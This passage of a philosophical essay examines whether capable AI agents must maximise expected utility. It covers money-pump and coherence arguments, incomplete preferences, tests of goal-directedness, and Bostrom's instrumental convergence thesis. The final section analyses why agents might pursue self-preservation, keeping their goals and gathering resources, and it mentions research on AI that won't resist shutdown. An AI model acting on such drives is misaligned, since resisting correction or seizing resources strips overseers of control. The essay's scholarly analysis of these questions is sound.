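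The reply is less effective when the whole mind is strange. A defender of Davidson can ask what makes an alien's inner states beliefs about anything if nobody can understand how they relate to what it senses and does. But "nobody" is ambiguous. If it means no human, Davidson's argument requires every thinker to be understandable to humans, and there is little reason to expect that of every alien. If it means no possible interpreter, however clever, then an alien could bewilder us and still have beliefs, and we could predict very little about its observable behaviour from knowing that it is rational.

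### Is agency a natural kind?

Some writers on AI safety have recently argued that agency is not a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world divides up. Gold is a standard example, whereas what counts as a weed depends on what gardeners want. On this view, a person is a collection of impulses, emotions and habits, and "agent" is a convenient summary of how they behave together. The summary works well when people apply it to each other, because they are built alike, but it might mislead them about an AI system that reaches its decisions in another way. The view is inspired by Parfit's account of personal identity, in which the question of whether someone is still the same person is a question about other facts, such as how far their memories and character have carried over.

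The argument is mainly a warning about how an ideal of agency can shape expectations of real agents. People who think that agents form a natural kind may also think that a true agent would pursue its goals with perfect consistency. They may then see real agents as unfinished versions of this ideal, and be tempted to expect them to get closer to it as they become more capable.

Critics reply that the argument needs a clearer standard for what counts as a natural category. Many philosophers call a category natural if it is useful in science, and agency is arguably as useful as many categories in biology. A stricter standard might exclude those biological categories too. Critics also say that the argument wrongly treats agency and rationality as the same thing, since one can describe a creature as pursuing goals without assuming it does so perfectly. And evolution tends to favour goal-directed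 behaviour in any animal that can move, sense and handle things.

Chai and Railton (2025) give a fuller account that supports the critics in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They break agency down into seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the world, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing among them, planning, learning from the results, and doing all this without outside control. They call the combination a "functional kind" because together the capacities let a system reach a goal in varied circumstances. A sponge larva has only a modest share of them, but it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef, whereas a grain of sand might follow a similar path only because the current carried it.

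The larva and the grain differ regardless of who observes them, so agency is more than a convenient label. But the warning about ideals still applies. Chai and Railton doubt that one scale could rank every agent, since different agents have different mixtures of the capacities. Improving one capacity need not improve the others, and a system with plenty of all seven could still have inconsistent goals.

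Other researchers make rationality part of the definition of agency. Following Davidson, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define it as the capacity for actions that are intentional, rational and explicable by the agent's mental states. They model agents using active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a system chooses actions by comparing the outcomes it predicts with those it prefers, and also tries to reduce its uncertainty. If such an agent behaves strangely, Wilson and colleagues attribute this to its beliefs, its preferences or its assumptions about the world, never to the way it chooses. This approach is no evidence that other systems will be rational, because a modeller who is free to choose an agent's beliefs and preferences can make almost any behaviour look reasonable. It may still be a sensible way to design a system.

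### From believers to capable systems

Davidson's argument, with Cherniak's correction, makes it reasonable to expect anything we would call a believer to be minimally rational, in the sense that its actions fit its beliefs and desires more often than chance would explain. Expected utility maximisation is far more demanding. It requires always choosing as if picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Something can still be a believer if it holds contradictory beliefs that it never considers together, overlooks a very useful conclusion, or even has circular preferences.

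The argument also gives no reason to expect a capable system to have beliefs. Chai and Railton observe that people don't usually think of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as an agent, because it only makes predictions. Whether it has beliefs makes no difference to how much biologists can trust those predictions.

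## Must a capable agent have preferences that cannot be exploited?

A mind can have beliefs and desires even if its preferences are circular, but such preferences may put it at a disadvantage. Many writers on AI have thought this disadvantage so great that no very capable agent would keep them. Their reasoning, known as the coherence argument, has two premises.

1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
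2. Sufficiently capable agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable agents will maximise expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to papers by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro from 2007 and 2008 and to later essays by Yudkowsky, though Bales calls Yudkowsky's own views more nuanced. The argument is attractive because it assumes little, so if it works, it applies to any capable agent, whatever its goals or origin.

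### The four axioms

A bet that pays £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of £3, because 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. An expected utility maximiser chooses as if it were calculating a similar sum, with utilities (numbers for how much it values each outcome) instead of pounds and its own degrees of belief as the probabilities.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this description if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. "X ≽ Y" means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and "X ≻ Y" means it strictly prefers X to Y.

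- **Completeness:** for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. The agent can compare any two prospects.
- **Transitivity:** if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, likes tea at least as much as cocoa.
- **Independence:** if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for any Z and any probability p between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers tea to coffee will prefer a coin toss between tea and cocoa to a coin toss between coffee and cocoa.
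- **Continuity:** if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. Suppose someone prefers £100 to £1, and £1 to a wasp sting. They will give up the £1 for a chance of £100 if the risk of a sting is small enough, but not if a sting is almost certain.

The theorem does not cover what happens to an agent that violates an axiom. Using it in the coherence argument requires showing separately that each violation leads to losses, usually with a money pump.

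### Paying to go round in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker whose preferences run in a circle for understandable reasons. She prefers less sugar when she can't taste the difference, and she can't tell one lump from two, or two from three. But she can tell one lump from three, and she likes three better. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

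Suppose she will pay a penny to swap her cup for one she prefers. She starts with a one-lump cup and pays a penny to swap it for a three-lump cup, a second penny to swap that for a two-lump cup, and a third to return to the one-lump cup. She has paid three pence to end up with the cup she started with, and the trader can repeat the trades.

This version of the pump fails if she knows in advance that there will be exactly three offers, because she can reason backwards. She would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave her back at one lump and three pence poorer. She would rather stop at three lumps, so she accepts only the first offer and gets a cup she prefers to her original one for a penny.

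Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers. The trader first offers to go away for a penny, leaving her with her one-lump cup. If she refuses, he will offer two lumps in exchange for her cup, and if she refuses again, he will offer three, with no charge for either swap. She knows she would accept three lumps at the end, so at the second offer she would be choosing between two lumps and three, and would take two. Refusing to pay now therefore means ending up with two lumps, and she would rather have one lump and a penny less. She pays the penny, although she could have kept her cup for nothing by refusing every offer. With a longer series, Gustafsson raises the loss to over a million dollars.

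So foresight doesn't protect an agent with circular preferences from exploitation. But the axioms require much more than non-circular preferences, and the rest of the argument depends on whether money pumps can establish the other requirements too.

### Thornley's objection

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem supports the first premise. Writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent that fails to maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. Thornley checked these theorems and found that none of them implies this.

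Several of them never mention losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is one, and so are two similar results, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem.

Other results constrain only beliefs. According to the Dutch book argument, a bettor can lead an agent into bets that guarantee a loss if and only if the agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability. For example, someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't might pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. They would spend £1.20 and get back only £1 whatever the weather. But an agent whose beliefs follow the rules of probability could still have circular preferences.

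The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation, such as a doctor's rule for whom to treat given their test results. The theorem shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero chance. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so the doctor must already be able to say how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless operation.

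Critics replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that nobody lists them all in a plain-English summary. That is a fair defence of the people who wrote the summaries, but if capable agents might lack complete preferences, the completeness assumption is too important to leave out.

### Living with a preferential gap

Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and might still prefer neither if the egg came with an extra dollar. This is a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars would prefer whichever pile gained a dollar.

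A money pump for gaps involves three options, such as the egg (A), the album (B), and the egg minus a dollar (A−). The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for B, and then B for A−. The agent has no reason to refuse either trade, so it might accept both and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

But the agent has no reason to accept either trade. Thornley suggests that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will then refuse A− and keep B. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it had no preference between B and A−.

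Thornley argues that this works in general if the agent knows what offers are coming, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could go against its preferences only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X when the agent prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and an agent with foresight would not have given up X to choose between two worse options.

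The coffee drinker could use the same rule, but only by going against her preferences. By the time the trader offers three lumps, she has turned down two, which she prefers to three, so the rule would make her keep one lump even though she would rather have three. This is a good reason to treat circles and gaps differently, because an agent with gaps can avoid the pump without going against its preferences.

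### Should an agent remember what it turned down?

Yudkowsky replied that completeness is easy to establish, because if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction is profitable and the agent won't object. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule would object to any swap that left it with something worse than an option it had turned down. Yudkowsky responded that a rock also escapes the complete class theorem if we say that it has no preferences, and he asked for a concrete example of something powerful whose behaviour is incoherent but not dominated.

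For example, suppose an agent is very good at obtaining both the egg and the album. Faced with a single choice between them, it might take either, even if the egg came with a dollar. But it would always choose the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. No utility function produces this pattern, even though none of these choices is dominated. If the egg and the album had equal utility, the agent would always choose the egg with a dollar over the album, and if their utilities differed, it would never choose the one with lower utility.

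Gustafsson's more fundamental objection is that the rule takes past options into account. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has. Once only B and A− remain, it no longer matters that A was available earlier, so choosing A− cannot be irrational. In his view, the mistake was giving up A in the first place, because doing so risked ending up with something worse and offered no prospect of anything better.

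He then shows how a trader could exploit an agent that ignores the past but takes this kind of precaution. The agent starts with the egg and knows that it will get up to four offers, and that accepting any of them ends the bargaining:

1. keep the egg and pay one dollar
2. keep the egg and pay two dollars
3. swap the egg for the album
4. swap the egg for the album and pay one dollar.

The agent can keep the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers. But at the fourth offer it might pay a dollar for the album, since it has no preference between that and keeping the egg. To avoid this, it would take the free album at the third offer. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between the free album and keeping the egg at a cost of two dollars, and the agent could choose either. Since refusing the first offer risks a two-dollar loss and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to keeping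 the egg for one dollar, it accepts the first offer and pays the dollar.

An agent that remembers what it has turned down does not need these precautions. It knows it would never pay two dollars after refusing to pay one, or pay for the album after refusing it for free, so it can safely refuse the first offer.

Gustafsson may be right that past options are irrelevant to what rationality requires, but the coherence argument is a prediction about capable agents. Of two systems with the same gaps in their preferences, the one that keeps a record of the options it has refused will do better, whether or not philosophers would call its choices rational. The rule does require memory and foresight, so complete preferences might be easier for a simpler agent.

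### Would the gaps close?

Even if an agent can live safely with gaps, it might have a reason to get rid of them. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that it often will. Wentworth had previously defended incomplete preferences, but the AI researcher Nate Soares changed his mind. The article imagines its two authors, John Wentworth and David Lorell, sharing a pizza and swapping it for another only if neither objects. Each has a score for every topping:

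| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom. But John will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto one from anchovy to pepperoni, so as a pair they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom even when they could have got pepperoni in two swaps.

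A contract would help them both. Suppose they expect ten chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and twenty to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John agrees to allow all ten of the first kind, and David agrees to toss a coin each time and allow about half of the second kind. On average, they get as much anchovy as before, but ten more pepperoni pizzas and ten fewer mushroom ones. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps like these are unstable, because an agent can do better by its own standards if it commits to filling them in.

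Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a tension in this story. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but never when they trade. If they could see that pepperoni was coming, they could accept the anchovy first without a contract. Thornley points out that if they couldn't see it coming, they would never learn that they had missed anything, and so would have no reason to change.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or training might supply the missing foresight by shaping a short-sighted agent in advance. This may well happen, but whether it favours complete preferences depends on the environment. Thornley imagines a case where, half the time, choosing the album would lead to a later offer of the egg plus a dollar, and the other half, choosing the egg would lead to a later offer of the album plus a dollar. A short-sighted agent would miss an improvement on its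 choice half the time, whether it always chose the egg, always chose the album or tossed a coin. Giving the agent a preference between the two helps only if one kind of offer is more common than the other.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that gaps in an agent's preferences need not lead to dominated strategies. His agent follows a refined version of a choice rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley. It picks any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. Such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen, provided that it plans ahead properly.

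Petersen also considers whether an agent's past choices might gradually close the gaps in its preferences, a worry he calls trammelling. Suppose the agent can take either an album or an egg plus a dollar on Monday, and either another album or a plain egg on Tuesday. If it takes the album on Monday and the egg on Tuesday, it will have one of each, but the opposite choices would have given it one of each and a dollar. So once it has taken the album on Monday, the rule makes it take the album on Tuesday too. After many such choices, it might behave like an agent with complete preferences.

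Petersen replies that in cases like this the agent has only carried out one of several plans that were acceptable at the start. A mule that can't compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them. If it sets off towards the hay, we can predict after a few steps that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. When options turn up that the agent had never considered, its earlier choices can restrict its later ones, but Petersen proves that if the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not between groups, its choice among the best members of each group always remains open.

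Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning. If the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete, an observer still has to deal with that behaviour. This matters to Thornley, who hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that won't resist being switched off. But for a predictor who has not yet seen the agent choose, Petersen's result undermines the first premise, because the agent can be undominated without having complete preferences from which the predictor could work out its choice.

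### Would anyone exploit the agent?

Bales is more sympathetic to the money pump for completeness and suspects that it works for modelling an AI's behaviour. He still rejects the coherence argument, partly because nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent could violate continuity by paying a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, another to avoid a 1% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. Each penny buys a safer prospect, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss, even if the payments seem excessive. Gustafsson also offers only what he calls almost a money pump for continuity.

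The second premise is also doubtful because it assumes that the process that makes an agent capable will also make it immune to money pumps. Bales doubts that full immunity would be worth what it would take to achieve, since a weakness does no harm unless someone exploits it. To run a pump, an opponent usually has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. For example, only someone with access to a rare mineral can profit from an AI's circular preferences about it. Exploitation might be easier if opponents could read the AI's source code, a possibility that Bales mentions but does not explore.

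Immunity to money pumps also gives an agent little protection against a determined opponent. Fraudsters lie, employers use their economic power, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. These tactics work even on someone with consistent preferences. An AI developer worried about losses on the stock market might do better to improve the system's understanding of finance than to check it for circular preferences.

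Consistency also requires computation, and Bales notes that maximising expected utility becomes intractable when an agent describes the world in enough detail. The agent could use a cruder description, which would lose detail, or an approximation, which would allow some inconsistency. An agent with circular preferences also might not want to repair them in a successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to replace C with A, even though its builder prefers C.

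Successful organisations seem to tolerate the same weakness. On a three-person board, Alice and Bob might prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol might prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice might prefer Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board circular preferences, even if each member's preferences are consistent. Many company boards still vote this way despite fierce competition. Bales infers that the weakness seldom causes serious trouble in practice, or that the benefits of voting outweigh it. The example shows that competition doesn't always eliminate circular preferences, though it is only suggestive about single minds, since boards are groups.

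Bales accepts a weaker version of the argument, that pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards behaviour that is harder to exploit, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. That seems right, and it seems to apply to any other capable agent that has preferences. An agent has strong reason not to pay repeatedly to return to the same place, because its losses can grow until its resources run out. The case for comparing every pair of options is much weaker, since an agent with a memory can avoid exploitation without doing so.

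If we knew only that an alien merchant had prospered for centuries, we could reasonably expect it not to buy back its own cargo at a loss every week. But we could not infer that it had a price for everything it owned, or that a single utility function described all its choices. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has raised the further problem that any behaviour fits some utility function.

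## If any behaviour can be called utility maximisation, what does coherence predict?

Shah's argument depends on constructing a utility function from behaviour, such as that of a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. For every possible history of the world so far, the function assigns 1 to whatever the creature in fact does next and 0 to everything else it could have done. Nothing could score higher, so the creature is a perfect expected utility maximiser. If points add up over time, every later move after a wrong one must also score 0. Otherwise the creature might do better by making one wrong move that kept it alive to collect more points.

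The axioms allow this because they put no limits on what an agent may care about. Grace mentions a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays again to come home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted to visit Paris and then return. Likewise, the coffee drinker who spent three pence to get back her original cup wasn't exploited if she enjoyed swapping cups. We call her three pence a loss only because we assume she cares about coffee and money.

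Philosophers had already met this problem. John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to staying at home, but would rather stay at home than go to Rome. These preferences are circular unless staying at home after an offer of Rome is a different option from staying at home after an offer of mountaineering. Maurice might think that only the second is cowardly. If the options are split this way, his preferences form an ordinary ranking. Broome worries that if we can always split options like this, the requirement of transitivity rules nothing out.

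Shah objected to the idea that mathematics alone shows that a very intelligent AI must pursue goals. A highly intelligent expert system, for example, might answer questions without caring about anything. On balance, he still found it reasonable to expect that advanced AI systems would care about something, but he regarded this as an assumption about how people will build them.

### Grace's reply

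Grace answers that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, while predictions concern what is probable. A loaded die can produce any sequence of rolls that a fair die can, but someone who knows it is loaded should still bet differently. Coherence could likewise make some behaviour much more likely without ruling anything out.

An observer can invent preferences and beliefs that justify any behaviour, but Grace explains that coherence still changes the probabilities because it depends on the preferences and beliefs a creature really has. Suppose the twitching creature actually wants food and shelter. Its twitching maximises the invented utility function, but the creature is still failing by its own standards. If it can notice this and change, it probably will.

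Grace's main example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. Finally, it accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, and can't attend the morning classes or use the gym during the day.

Suppose the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and to save money, but weighs these aims differently each time. When it upgrades, it treats the morning classes as worth at least $2 a week. When it takes the discount, it treats those classes and all other daytime use as worth no more than $1 altogether. No fixed weighting of the two aims could justify both decisions, although an observer could still excuse them by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to things. If the assistant resolves the conflict,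 it will refuse at least one of the deals, but we can't say in advance which.

Grace also describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there. The other couple want to go out, but one partner insists on climbing a mountain and the other on swimming in the sea, so neither will let the car leave. The cars behave identically for now, but the second is much more likely to drive off later.

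### How the pressure could act

Any of Grace's three routes to coherence could change the assistant. It might notice that it is wasting money and revise how it weighs its aims, its developers might see the gym bills and retrain it, or users might switch to a rival that wastes less.

Self-correction is the most demanding route, and AI Impacts lists four conditions for it. The mind must be able to detect the conflict, which may be hard if its preferences are scattered or vague. The likely loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must also motivate the mind to become coherent, but the mind might instead conclude that losing money is good, since every trade that led to the loss was good. Finally, the mind must be able to change its own preferences.

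Makers can change a system without any of this happening inside it, but they don't always want coherence. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and whose AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent if it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The owner still has a reason to change it, because together they could have bought a ball for $2 less.

Competition requires even less of the mind. *Agency and Coherence* gives the hypothetical example of replicators, things that copy themselves, with randomly assigned reflexes. Some would turn one thing into another, then into a third, and back into the first. Replicators that avoided this waste could presumably make more copies, even if none had ever noticed a conflict.

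Grace also suspects that becoming more coherent usually makes a mind more goal-directed in the everyday sense. A company that changes its chief executive every week, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its core business the next, wastes effort. It would get further by settling on either plan. Grace expects a mind that resolves its conflicts to become a less wasteful version of what it was, because very few ways of resolving them would make it want one exact sequence of twitches.

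One of Grace's examples is less convincing. A creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, and Grace expects it to settle on a single price, such as twelve. But this is a preferential gap, and an agent with memory and foresight can keep such gaps without losing anything. The pressure to change should be much stronger on the gym assistant, which loses a dollar every week.

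Continued human incoherence is some evidence that the pressure towards coherence is weak. Many people, for example, persist in choosing inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles that tests the independence axiom. But Grace leaves the strength of the pressure open and gives two reasons to be cautious about this evidence. First, well-designed computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so machines could become coherent faster than people have. Second, other pressures may have favoured apparent incoherence in humans, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal.

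Shah and Grace disagreed less than it seemed. Shah accepted that a system with weak or conflicting goals might come under pressure to pursue goals more consistently. He objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all, and Grace agreed that a system with no goals probably doesn't face that pressure.

### What counts as a preference?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Grace's reply missed the main difficulty. If coherence depends on a creature's real preferences, someone has to say what those are. Grace had suggested in a footnote that a preference might be whatever tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo replied that this again defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's objection still applies. He thought the debate still needed an account of what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximiser, and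 that a stronger argument that AI systems will become maximisers can't supply one.

Ngo compared utility to the health points in video games. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about the value of having more. Real people also die if they suffer too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Another participant replied that it would be a great advance to prove that the best way to prioritise patients involved giving each of them such a score. Ngo agreed that a score might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but thought it would be a bad guide to designing an artificial liver, which requires an understanding of cells and tissues.

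Ngo is right that the example of the two cars makes the problem look easier than it is. Anyone can look through a car window and see two people arguing, but nobody knows in general where to look for the two sides of a conflict within a single mind. Still, we can often recognise conflict without a finished theory of preference. If a man sets his alarm for six every night but turns it off and goes back to sleep every morning, we can reasonably expect him to change one habit or the other.

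It is harder to tell with an unfamiliar kind of mind. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way through small mazes, one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached its destination. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached its destination in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It might have had a slight desire for keys, or it might have wrongly expected to need one.

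Since behaviour alone couldn't settle such questions, Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs called probes to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and its destination, and some of the moves the model was planning. The model's actions broadly fitted this map. This is evidence of something like beliefs and plans, but it doesn't show whether the model wanted the key.

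### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Another way to answer Shah is to accept that every behaviour fits some goal and ask whether the goal helps predict the behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as a maximiser. To predict the twitching creature, a program could simply print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the whole world and searched for the action with the best consequences would be far longer and would predict no better.

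Shah's utility functions don't help us predict behaviour, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a robot makes ten moves, each in one of four directions. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. For each sequence, we can construct a utility function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to all others. One of these functions will fit the robot perfectly, but we can't tell which until the robot has finished. If we consider them all equally likely beforehand, the actual sequence has a probability of about one in a million, which is no better than guessing at random.

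Suppose instead that the robot is heading for one of four balloons, each equally likely, and that it takes the best available move 90% of the time. If it goes straight to one balloon, and only one move is best at each step, this hypothesis gives its path a probability of 0.25 × 0.9^10, or about 1 in 11. That is roughly 90,000 times the probability given by guessing. The goal is useful because we could describe it before the robot moved.

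Beating a random guess isn't enough to establish a goal, because a simple mechanism might predict the same path. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two kinds of description directly, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. They describe a "device" by a rule that connects what it has just sensed and done to what it does next, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues with occasional random mistakes. If the observer initially considers the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

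P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability that the agent descriptions together gave the behaviour, and D is the probability that the device descriptions gave it.

The researchers moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, then scored both kinds of description on each path. The scores measure surprise, so lower is better. Each extra point means the path was about 2.7 times less probable under that description.

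| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The path of the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was about 940 times (e^6.85) more probable under the agent description than under the device description. The agent description also did better for the triangle that took a roundabout route to the blue balloon, so something can be an agent without being efficient. The device description was far better for the triangle that turned at each wall, even though a person watching it might say that it wanted to avoid walls. Neither description predicted the random moves well.

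The result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. When the triangle set off for one balloon and then changed course for another, the device description scored 64.5. Describing the triangle as an agent with one fixed goal scored worse, at 92.1, but describing it as an agent that could change its goal scored best, at 30.3. Orseau and colleagues chose the four possible goals by hand, which nobody could do for an alien. They also treat mistakes as random, whereas an average chess player who loses to a grandmaster makes mistakes for reasons such as not looking far enough ahead.

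Shah raised a related objection to judging a system by the best available way to predict it. Many people who know little about computers can best predict a laptop by imagining that it is pursuing some goal, but it would be strange for them to worry that the laptop might take over the world.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid Shah's trivial goals by restricting what a goal can be about. They note that if goals can be about a system's own actions, any system that acts predictably gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness. They therefore let the observer choose something else, such as whether a mouse gets some cheese. If the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. But a strongly goal-directed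 system can get a low score if the observer measures the wrong thing.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no test can avoid such choices. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, so the observer needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a matter of perspective instead of an objective feature of a system.

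Even if observers have to choose a principle, they can test whether a particular choice works. They can write down that the triangle's goal is to reach the balloon, then move the balloon and see whether the triangle follows. If the triangle goes to the balloon's old location, the goal was a poor description, however well it fitted the first path.

### What a believer in the pressure should predict

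Someone who thinks pressure towards coherence is important should expect conflicts between preferences to disappear sooner when they cause large, repeated losses than when the losses are small or rare. The gym assistant should stop overpaying soon after someone starts checking the bills, but might choose inconsistently for years between two equally priced brands of soap. Its new behaviour should resemble a less wasteful version of the old, and should be easier to predict by assuming a simple goal, even in new situations. The view gives no reason to expect any of this of a calculator, which has no preferences to make consistent.

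The strongest evidence against an important general pressure towards coherence would be a system that met all four of AI Impacts' conditions and still kept losing heavily because of the same conflict. Further evidence would be makers repeatedly selecting systems for success and the selected systems being no more consistent than the rejected ones. Inventing a utility function that fits the behaviour would not answer this evidence, because a prediction defended that way is compatible with any behaviour.

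Local repairs would be harder to interpret. The assistant might learn never to upgrade a gym membership but still make the same mistake with a phone contract. That would be evidence of pressure to avoid a particular loss, but little reason to expect the assistant's preferences to become coherent overall. A simple repair can also weaken the pressure for deeper change, since the assistant no longer loses money at the gym.

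## Do different goals lead to the same means?

We could know that a mind's preferences were perfectly consistent without knowing what it wanted. We could still predict some of its behaviour if minds with very different goals tended to seek the same things as means to those goals.

Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would adopt similar means even if their goals differed. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) illustrate his reasoning with a system that always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If it predicts that its own destruction would mean fewer paperclips, it has a reason to stay in working order. For similar reasons, it would gather resources and resist changes to its goal. Omohundro called these tendencies, along with self-improvement, "basic AI drives". Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading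 because it suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to fill out a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

Bostrom calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because achieving them would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He discusses five of these convergent goals and reasons an agent might not pursue them.

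| Intermediate goal | Why it helps | When an agent might not bother |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can keep working towards its final goal | It is software and can leave an exact copy behind |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will pursue what it wants now | Partners will trust it only if it adopts a new goal |
| Thinking better | It makes fewer bad decisions | It can get reliable advice from an expert |
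| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | The technology costs more to develop than it would save |
| More resources | Almost any project needs matter and energy | Rivals already hold everything within reach |

The list does not include perfect coherence. Bostrom points out that an agent that never bets has little to lose from beliefs that break the rules of probability, and that correcting those beliefs takes effort.

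### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow separates two claims within Bostrom's thesis, that power, resources and technology would be useful to an agent with almost any goal, and that such an agent will probably pursue them. For example, Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is very unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might not work.

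Our predictor needs the second claim, which also depends on drawbacks, risks and alternatives. Suppose an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or redesign itself would only delay the delivery. Bostrom imagines an agent with a goal that seems just as modest, making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but an expected utility maximiser would keep checking as long as it had no better option and checking had no drawbacks.

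Some people reply that resources and technology will cost a superintelligent agent very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that its costs are low without knowing what it wants. This seems only partly right. A more capable agent can often do the same job with less time and material, whatever its goal. But whether it minds the time the job still takes, as the milk carrier does, depends on its goal.

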